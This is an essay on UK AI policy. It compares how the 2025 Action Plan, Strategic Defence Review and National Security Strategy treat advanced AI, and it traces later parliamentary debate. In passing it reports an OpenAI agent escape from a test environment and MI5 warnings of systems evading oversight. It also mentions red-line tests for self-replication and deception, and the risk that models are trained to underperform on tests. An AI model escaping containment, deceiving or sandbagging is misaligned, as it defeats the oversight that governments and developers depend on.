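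| Advance understanding of security risks | Maintain the institute and its staff, and develop the NCSC's expertise in AI | None |

Two of the three pillars aim to expand AI. The third aims to understand its risks, which is more modest than aiming to reduce them. One of the third pillar's stated purposes is to "manage economic disruption". This is the strategy's only hint that AI might disrupt the economy, and it proposes no measures to manage that disruption. According to Westminster Brief's *National Security Strategy*, the minister presenting the strategy in the Commons described an ambition to "embed national security in our artificial intelligence agenda". That is a fair description, because the pillars add security to a programme that already existed for economic growth.

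Ministers called the institute "a central plank" of this work and the largest government team in the world dedicated to AI security. Clifford had wanted its research to grow, but the strategy promises only to maintain the institute and does not repeat the promise to give it a basis in law. Under the strategy, no model capability and no finding by the institute would oblige a minister to act.

### Sentences from the Action Plan

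Much of the passage on AI comes from the Action Plan, which the UK government had published in January. Some sentences moved across almost unchanged:

| Subject | Action Plan, January 2025 | Security Strategy, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of sovereign compute | "enable the UK to quickly and independently allocate compute to national priorities" | "enable us to quickly and independently allocate compute to national priorities" |
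| Its size | "almost certainly be the smallest component of the UK's overall compute portfolio" | The same words |
| Ambition | "serious players at multiple layers of the 'AI stack'" | "serious players in multiple layers of the critical technologies" used in advanced AI |
| Access from abroad | "reciprocal agreements and partnerships with like-minded partners" | The same words, followed by "particularly the US" |
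| Complementary capabilities | Partnerships would "give the UK access to" them | Britain "must grow" them |

Departments often reuse wording that ministers have already agreed, to avoid having the same argument again. The repeated sentences are therefore weak evidence of what anyone expected of AI in June 2025, and the changes in wording are more informative.

In the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Clifford's sentence about partnerships referred to computing power that Britain would use abroad. Agreements with other countries would give British researchers access to kinds of supercomputer that Britain lacked. The partner he named was the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. In the National Security Strategy, the sentence covers technologies in general, the partner is the United States, and Britain has to develop something of its own to offer in return.

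The National Security Strategy adapts text from the Action Plan but leaves out its forecast for 2029 and its asymmetric bet. The forecast would have suited the strategy better than the Action Plan, because it concerned national security as much as the economy. It also matched the strategy's timescale, which runs to the end of this Parliament, in 2029 at the latest. Officials may have dropped the forecast because the rest of government had never agreed to it, or because they disliked dated predictions. Without the bet, the strategy gives no reason to expand compute 20-fold rather than fivefold or a hundredfold.

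Clifford wanted Britain to create national champions in AI. The National Security Strategy instead predicts that "countries" will use many different levers to encourage champions at the frontier of AI. It says complete independence "will not always be possible" for Britain in technologies such as AI and quantum computing. It proposes "a baseline level of sovereign capability", including the Sovereign AI Unit and the expanded compute, and reliance on partners for much of the rest.

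This is probably closer to what Britain can afford. But the strategy does not specify how high the baseline is, so nobody can tell whether the country has reached it. The baseline might mean enough computing power to keep hospitals and the tax system running if a foreign supplier withdrew, or enough to train a competent model from scratch, which would cost many times more.

### Asymmetric advantage

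In military writing, an asymmetric strategy is one in which the weaker side avoids the stronger side's strengths, as a guerrilla army does. The government used the term slightly differently. Its competitors could win through scale, so Britain would look for "a specialised edge in a wider global ecosystem", which means being very good at a few things that other countries need. This helps against rivals and gives allies a reason to share what they have.

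The word "asymmetric" therefore changed meaning between January, when Clifford's bet used it for the difference between the risks of investing too little and too much, and June, when the strategy used it for the difference between large countries and a medium-sized one. The latter difference would exist whether or not AI improved.

Ministers called the institute "a prime example" of the approach, pointing out that it had recruited its talent from outside the public sector. It is a good example in some ways, because testing a model costs far less than training one and few governments had the institute's access to Claude Mythos Preview. But this specialised edge depends on access that somebody else controls. After the White House's reported request to American companies in September 2026, the institute still had its expertise but not the newest American models to test.

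The institute got its access back within weeks. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported on 12 October that the White House had reversed its ban after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The American government may have restored access because it valued the institute's work, which would be asymmetric advantage working as intended. It may instead have done so as a favour or because the companies wanted it, and in either of those cases it could withdraw access again.

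### Scrutiny in Parliament

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of 22 MPs and peers, opened an inquiry in the month the strategy was published and reported on 27 March 2026. It largely accepted the government's account of the threats. Its main complaint was the gap between ministers' promises and their plans for delivering them. Companies had asked for delivery dates, which the Defence Review has and the strategy mostly lacks. The committee acknowledged that ministers might have private milestones and good reasons for keeping them secret, but it could not check progress without seeing them.

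The committee also struggled to find out who was responsible for the technology commitments. In January 2026 DSIT, then in charge of AI policy, declined to send a minister to the final hearing, arguing that each department should answer for the science and technology within its own remit. The technology secretary later agreed to appear, but they could not find a date before the report was due. techUK told the committee that the government had not formally consulted technology companies enough while preparing the strategy.

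The most useful part of the inquiry for AI concerned the word "sovereign". The strategy uses it throughout without a definition, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the minister responsible for coordinating the strategy, confirmed that the government had no agreed written one. DSIT had published its own in July 2025, so presumably other departments had not adopted it. Witnesses suggested several ways to fill the gap:

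- Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute thought that sovereignty in AI could mean being able to develop, host, understand, test and govern systems.
- Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, would start from threat scenarios and work out what each one required. He wanted at least enough scientific understanding for the government to be "a smart customer".
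- Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore, wanted a framework that separated capabilities needing assured national control from those that Britain could safely share.

Crawford's reason was that partnerships can give an ally a "strategic veto" if parts, software updates or permissions fail to arrive when British forces need them. He was discussing weapons, but his point applies at least as well to access to American AI models. The White House made its request a few months later.

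Think tanks and campaigners disagreed about how far Britain should depend on the United States. The Council on Geostrategy considered complete sovereignty "realistically near impossible". Rachel Ellehuus, head of the defence think tank RUSI, saw room for more partnership with both America and Europe, for example in cloud systems. Rethinking Security, a civil society group, pointed to Britain's "continued acute dependence on the United States". By early 2026 Nick Witney of the European Council on Foreign Relations was arguing that Britain should reduce that dependence.

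The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked for a written definition with different levels of sovereignty, a list of priority technologies and an addendum naming the minister responsible for each commitment. The government accepted none of these in its reply, which the committee published exactly a year after the strategy. Ministers preferred "a flexible approach" to a strict definition. They argued that a published list would go out of date and might reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states. They had assigned objectives to lead departments internally, and offered to update the committee in public or confidential sessions.

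The point about revealing weaknesses is a reasonable objection to a detailed list but a weak one to a definition, which would reveal nothing about any particular technology. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of the reply, in which ministers reassured businesses by pointing to the 17 sensitive areas of the economy that they already publish under the National Security and Investment Act.

The reply also describes the National Risk Register, the government's main public paper on risk. The register is the open version of a classified assessment, and ministers said they withheld only a small number of highly sensitive areas. Officials publish it so that emergency planners and companies can prepare, and the committee wanted the new UK Resilience Academy to check plans against its "reasonable worst-case scenarios". In June 2026 the latest edition was still that of January 2025, which predates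 the strategy, Claude Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents with AI agents. Ministers may have revised the classified assessment since, but councils and hospitals are not allowed to read it and so cannot use it for planning.

Few MPs pursued the matter. Matt Western, the committee's chair, said when he opened a Commons debate on its work at the end of June that he had hoped for a flood of contributions and expected "one or two", according to Westminster Brief.

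### What ministers added in 2026

By mid-October 2026 the government had not published a revised strategy. It had supplemented the 2025 strategy with speeches, plans and promises of legislation, some of which went well beyond the original text.

In her speech on 28 April, Kendall made the kind of forecast that the strategy lacks, saying that AI would do weeks of software engineering in hours by the end of 2027. Healey repeated this forecast to defence staff six weeks later. Kendall also said that AI models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Over the four years that the strategy might last, capabilities would grow 64-fold at the slower rate and about 4,000-fold at the faster one.

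Kendall's forecast for 2027 is less bold than it sounds. The best agents METR tested in spring 2026 had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Two working weeks is 80 hours, five times as long, and at Kendall's rate agents would get there in about nine months. But METR's measure only requires an agent to succeed half the time, so an agent could meet the forecast and still be unreliable at an engineer's actual job.

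Kendall also adjusted the policy on partners. She defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and increasing resilience in national priorities, about five weeks before the government told the committee that it did not want a strict definition of sovereign capability. She noted that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* promised a plan for AI hardware and a focus on a few things "so crucial that we can never be cut out". This gives asymmetric advantage a clearer purpose, which is now to ensure that anyone who excludes Britain also loses by it.

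According to RUSI, Kendall wanted to keep a deep relationship with the United States while working more closely with other "middle power" nations. The strategy had also recommended ties with technologically advanced countries such as Japan and South Korea, but singled out the United States for access to AI.

The government changed its work on cyber defence in response to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release in April after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Dan Jarvis, then security minister, announced plans for a national capability to find and repair such flaws at machine speed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* invited leading AI companies to help build it and promised £90 million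 to strengthen the defences of smaller businesses. The strategy had said that the NCSC would develop expertise in AI and cyber security, but it did not anticipate that a single model would make the government move faster.

Ministers went further after the summer's incidents. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous AI among the measures of 12 October, alongside wider use of frontier AI to protect government systems. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible vulnerabilities. The preparation for autonomous AI incidents is the first of these additions to deal directly with AI systems acting on their own. The strategy did not name this risk, though its phrase "risks that emerge" could have covered it.

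Narayan's language that day was also far from the strategy's. He said that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", and thought a breach of Britain's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, so his claim, taken literally, went further than any in the three 2025 documents. His concern about dependence was better founded. Woollacott quotes him describing foreign control of the technologies Britain relies on as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". That problem already existed in June 2025, when officials wrote "particularly the US" and presented this reliance as a solution.

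The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ gave the Cabinet a similar message in a private briefing in October, according to Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, which relayed a report in The Times. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had warnings and did too little. The briefing was part of a roughly annual threat review, and no particular attack had prompted it. Some in government worried that existing policy might not keep up with the risks.

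## The three documents compared

The government published the three documents between January and June 2025, and they treat advanced AI quite differently. The table compares them on five questions. The last question has two rows, one of which is for triggers, meaning events that oblige somebody to act.

| Question | Action Plan | Defence Review | Security Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for advanced AI | "frontier AI", undefined | "Artificial General Intelligence", defined in a footnote | "transformative AI", undefined |
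| Dated claim about AI | "by 2029 we can expect AI to be a dominant factor" | Absent | Absent |
| Condition | "If progress continues at the rate of the last 5 years" | Absent | "if they can secure a first-adopter advantage" |
| Risk from the models themselves | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Money or duty | "at least 20x by 2030", for public supercomputers | "a protected Defence AI Investment Fund" | "Maintain the AI Security Institute" |
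| Trigger | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The condition in the National Security Strategy applies to its claim that the frontrunners in technology could achieve predominance, for which it gives no date. The strategy also promises measures against AI risks, worded broadly enough to cover dangerous models, but does not mention them explicitly.

### Where they differ

The AI Opportunities Action Plan makes the boldest forecast of the three documents, with both a year and a condition, but it commits the government least. Ministers accepted nearly all of Clifford's recommendations without endorsing his forecast, so no department had to defend it or budget for it.

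The Strategic Defence Review uses the most precise term, AGI, but does little with it. Nearly all the tasks it proposes for AI are ones the armed forces already do, such as finding targets, reading intelligence and processing invoices. The Elcano Royal Institute thought the review's concepts looked like a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the idea, popular among American strategists in the 1990s, that sensors, networks and precise weapons would transform war. The digital targeting web fits that description well, but AGI does not, because a general system might take over the planning that the web is meant to speed up.

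The National Security Strategy gives a single sentence to the largest possibility, that one country might pull decisively ahead of the others. It is more specific about the consequences of damage to undersea cables than about those of transformative AI. A graphic puts the cost of repairing a cable at up to £1 million for fibre optics and £100 million for power.

### Why they differ

Authorship probably explains the most about how the documents differ. Clifford wrote alone and could present a judgement as his own. The defence reviewers were also outsiders, but they received more than 8,000 responses, put their ideas to panels of over 150 senior experts, and kept the defence secretary, the prime minister and the chancellor informed throughout, writing that there should be "no surprises". Statements that get through such a process tend to be ones few people dispute, such as the statement that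 forecasts of AGI are uncertain but shortening. The Security Strategy had to represent the views of every department.

The Strategic Defence Review makes dated forecasts on other subjects, so general caution about forecasting doesn't explain its caution about AI. It expects China's nuclear arsenal to double to 1,000 warheads by 2030 and says the Arctic is likely to be ice-free each summer by 2040. There are decent reasons to be more cautious about AI. Satellites can measure sea ice and analysts can count missile silos, but there is no agreed test for AGI. METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete was only three months old when the review came out.

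The planning horizon explains less of the difference between the documents. The Strategic Defence Review looked ahead to 2040, which may be why it mentioned AGI at all. But the National Security Strategy covers almost exactly the period of Clifford's forecast, so its shorter horizon should have made that forecast more relevant.

The case for the Treasury's influence is circumstantial. Ministers told the defence reviewers to work within a budget rising to 2.5% of GDP. Forecasting that AGI would arrive by a certain year would have raised the question of how much preparation would cost, and the reviewers had no spare money for it. Clifford had no such limit and gave no total cost. But forecasts can also help departments win money. The Security Strategy came with a promise to spend 5% of GDP on national security by 2035, and a dated warning about AI would have helped justify it. Treasury pressure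 could therefore explain the review's vagueness, but it is a poor explanation for the strategy's.

Relations with the United States explain what officials left out about risk better than what they left out about timing. American companies talk openly about AGI, and the US government had no obvious reason to object to a British forecast of it. But it disliked warnings about safety, and the British government was seeking a new technology partnership with the US, which might have made a sentence about losing control of American models unwelcome. The strategy also does not name the frontrunners. The likeliest are the United States and China, and it would have been awkward to write that Britain's closest ally might achieve predominance over Britain as well. Still, Kyle had warned about losing control of AGI in a speech in Munich three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so a minister could say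 such things in public.

### A system that can do most computer work

Suppose an American company starts selling a system in 2028 that can do most of the work people now do at a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, drafting contracts and handling benefit claims. It is about as reliable as the staff it could replace, and cheaper. It would probably meet the Strategic Defence Review's definition of AGI if it worked unaided. Nobody could yet tell whether it was transformative AI, because that depends on effects that might take years to appear. All three documents would still apply, at least formally.

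#### Under the Action Plan

Under the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government would buy an advanced AI system in stages, an approach the plan calls "Scan > Pilot > Scale". A horizon-scanning team would match the system to problems in government, departments would spend small sums testing it, and a central service would fund wider use of whatever worked. The plan also recommends "contemplation" clauses in public contracts, which would require contractors to regularly assess and adopt newer technologies. A company running a telephone helpline for a department might then have to replace most of its staff with the system.

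Clifford would have given these choices to an AI lead for each of the government's five missions, supported by DSIT. Since the 2026 reorganisation, the responsible minister has sat in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The minister attends Cabinet, which should make arguments between departments easier to settle.

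The AI Opportunities Action Plan offers people who lose their jobs retraining, both for work with AI and more widely. That would be reasonable if AI changed only some occupations, but much less help if most office work changed at once. The plan also calls for Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, and in 2028 many of them would be halfway through courses for work the system could already do. It doesn't cover how the state would replace lost income tax, or whether it should ever slow adoption.

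One recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan comes close to a trigger. If evidence showed that regulators lacked the incentive to promote innovation, ministers were to consider a central body that could license trials of AI products, override the rules of individual sectors and take on liability for the risks. The condition concerns rules that are too tight, and the plan has no equivalent for rules that have become too loose.

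#### Under the Defence Review

By this point, the ministry's target of automating at least 20% of its human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028 would already be falling due. The Strategic Defence Review called that target "a minimum first step", and such a system could let the ministry automate much more. The defence secretary would decide how much more, and would receive an annual statement on how the design of the forces had changed. The chief of the defence staff would be in charge of that design, and the chief information officer would set the technical standards for the system.

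The Strategic Defence Review also expected the ministry's research organisation to look out for early scientific advances that could shape its capabilities in the long term. That is a general task, and the review gives nobody the job of deciding whether AGI has arrived. It says its plan could go faster if conditions got worse, but the reviewers had military conditions in mind. They left open whether a general system should help to plan operations and what British forces should do if Russia had one too. In 2026 the ministry promised regular briefings on frontier AI, which would help with the question about Russia if they continue.

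#### Under the Security Strategy

Officials following the strategy would have to speed up adoption and also understand the security risks. These instructions are in tension, because the possibility that first adopters could dominate makes adoption urgent, while understanding the risks takes time. The strategy does not settle which comes first or name the minister who would decide, though in practice it would probably be the prime minister.

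Some of the tools in the National Security Strategy might help the UK manage its dependence on foreign AI. The strategy promises annual national exercises to test the country's response to a crisis, and one of these could rehearse the sudden loss of a system that many offices rely on. It also describes an "activist" state, and cites the law that ministers used in 2025 to prevent the closure of the last British blast furnace. Ministers might intervene in a similar way to keep a British data centre open, or use their existing powers over foreign takeovers to stop the sale of a British AI company. Neither power would stop an American company from raising its prices or withdrawing its product. For that problem the strategy relies on partnership, which depends on the partner's continued willingness to cooperate.

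The National Security Strategy mentions economic disruption but does not set out how the government would respond if, for example, hundreds of thousands of office workers lost their jobs in 2028.

All three documents would push officials to adopt the system quickly. Neither the AI Opportunities Action Plan nor the National Security Strategy makes adoption wait for tests by the AI Security Institute. If the institute found that the system sometimes deceived its users, it could tell ministers, but a department could still sign the contract.

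### What Parliament asked

On 5 June 2025, three days after the Defence Review and nearly three weeks before the Security Strategy, a minister answered questions on the Action Plan in the Lords. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the minister described three parts to the government's approach: the existing regulators, an industry to check that AI products work as promised, and the question of what the arrival of AGI, superintelligence and newer models would mean. The minister therefore treated AGI as a separate problem, which Clifford had not done in the Action Plan.

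From November 2025 ministers had a standard answer to questions about superintelligence. Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of what superintelligent AI might do to national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in both the business and technology departments, replied on 7 November in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She wrote that more capable AI might make existing risks worse and create new ones, and that despite "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously".

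According to UK Parliament records, Narayan gave nearly the same answer to an MP on 3 December, and Lloyd gave it to another peer on 17 December. Narayan used it again on 21 January 2026, when he replied to a question about what the government was doing to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. He said the institute's job was to build evidence about risks, including loss of control, and added that the government was "preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress, which could have transformative impacts" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

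This is stronger than anything in the three documents because it addresses the pace of AI directly and commits the government to preparing for it. But Narayan described no preparation beyond the institute's research, and he gave no date, budget or condition. Boris Johnson's government had also promised, in 2021, to take the risk of AGI seriously. Since then the state had gained a research institute, which is worth having, but it can only tell ministers what might happen, and somebody else has to plan the response.

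In December 2025 an MP asked what steps the government was taking towards a single AI strategy for every department. Narayan replied that it already had a coordinated approach and pointed to the Action Plan, according to UK Parliament. That is a fair answer about growth but a weak one about AGI, which the plan never mentions. In March 2026 he answered a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for losing control of AI. According to UK Parliament, he accepted that models might behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts took the possibility seriously, and again pointed to the institute's research.

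#### The debates of early 2026

Most of the longer exchanges took place in the Lords. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for the debate. Fairfax's question quoted a recent threat update in which the head of MI5 publicly warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a risk the National Security Strategy does not name.

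Later that month peers asked how well prepared the country was for AI. A minister listed £500 million for sovereign AI and the AI Growth Zones, and a peer complained that the technology was outpacing the government in computing, skills and regulation, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister took "prepared" to mean ready to benefit from AI, as Clifford mostly did.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised superintelligence twice in four days. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government first answered on 26 January that people still debated how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable. It then turned to the opportunities and risks of "advanced transformative AI", so it was still using the strategy's term. The minister also told peers that the institute had seen a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, that further growth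 was "almost certain", and that the institute was tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control. Kyle had used the same 18-month period and the same phrase in Munich almost a year earlier.

On 29 January Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard. Lloyd argued against a moratorium on the grounds that Britain would be safest as a leader in AI. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that Lloyd believed the country had to embrace the technology to protect itself from it.

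Her argument has some force for a country that builds frontier models and could decide how to build them, but Britain mostly buys and tests them. A leading user of someone else's system learns about its faults but has no control over what the developer does next.

On 3 February a minister told peers that the institute tested frontier models "against clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months, according to Hansard. The institute has no power to stop the release of a model that crosses one of these lines. A peer in the same exchange said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and worried more about Britain's place in a global competition. The estimates that officials collected in 2023 ranged much more widely, from 2025 to never.

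Ministers' language on legislation weakened over the same period. In a written answer that still used the institute's old name, the government had promised proposals on the most powerful models that would put the institute on "a permanent footing" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). By February 2026, ministers were promising to "legislate where necessary", and to do so carefully (Hansard). Narayan had said in November that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI, including agents, at the point of use (UK Parliament). Under that approach, a financial regulator would supervise an agent that gives financial advice, and a medical regulator would supervise one that helps doctors.

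In May 2026, according to Hansard, Narayan named regulation at the point of use as one of three things the government was doing. An MP then told him that leading scientists and Nobel laureates were comparing the dangers of AI with those of nuclear and biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. No customer was using them, so there was no point of use at which a regulator could have acted. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the escape on 4 September, and he made his statement to Parliament three days later.

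### The case for silence

The best defence of the three documents is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a government that guesses will probably guess wrong. If the predicted date passes without incident, the next warning will be easier to ignore. Ministers might also spend heavily on a threat that turns out to be twenty years away, when they need money now to counter Russian submarines and fix slow procurement.

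Measures that make sense at any pace of AI progress do not depend on predicting dates correctly. Secure networks, good data and people who can test a model are useful whether AI matches human ability in 2028 or in 2060. The Strategic Defence Review goes furthest with this idea, because it sets no final design for the forces and calls for them to keep changing instead.

Triggers also have problems. They have to be based on something measurable, so developers could train models to stay just below the threshold or to do badly on the test. If a trigger is too sensitive, ministers will learn to dismiss it. If it is too strict, officials may still be waiting for it to be met when the danger appears in another form.

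### The case against it

Many of the measures do not suit every pace of AI progress. Training tens of thousands of AI professionals suits slow progress, but in the 2028 example it would waste public money and several years of the students' lives. Any plan to spend money on people or machines for decades depends on a guess about AI, and leaving that guess out of the text makes it harder to criticise.

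Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if the response takes less time than the warning allows. In spring 2026, the best agents METR tested could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about half the time. A month of work is about 160 hours, ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings away. If task length doubles every four months, agents would get there in about 13 months. If it doubles every eight months, they would need about 27. A law that takes two years to write and pass would arrive three months before agents reached that point in the slower case and eleven months after in the faster one. Two years may be optimistic, since more than eighteen months after ministers promised to consult on a frontier AI bill, they had not published one.

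Peers offered a precedent for deciding early. In the moratorium debate, one speaker praised Baroness Harding's comparison with the committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which drew up rules for human embryology in the 1980s. He said Warnock had worked through the moral question before the technology was available, according to the Church Times. That is true of the committee's most famous rule, which stopped researchers from growing embryos for more than 14 days, since scientists could not come close to that limit until decades later, when it was already law. But in vitro fertilisation itself was already available, and the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978.

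The comparison helps both sides. Warnock's committee could set a limit of 14 days, which means the same to everyone, while AI has no equivalent measure of general ability. But the institute already measures narrower abilities, such as the length of cyber task a model can complete, and a rule could use those measurements without defining AGI.

The government also plans for other uncertain events without predicting them. The Strategic Defence Review does not forecast a war with another major power, but it lists what Britain could expect in one, including missile attacks on infrastructure at home, sabotage and disruption of trade. It also recommends a law giving ministers reserve powers to mobilise industry and reservists if a crisis turned into a conflict. Both the list and the law are useful without a predicted date for the war. The Review could have included a similar page on AGI, listing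 its likely effects and the powers ministers might need.

Uncertainty about timing is a good reason to leave out a date, but it doesn't justify leaving out what officials would do if advanced AI arrived early. A first trigger could be modest. If the institute found, say, that agents could reliably complete a month of office work, the minister for AI might have 30 days to tell Parliament how each department would respond. Developers would have little reason to cheat on a test that only obliged ministers to make a plan, and if the institute never made that finding, the rule would have required almost no work.
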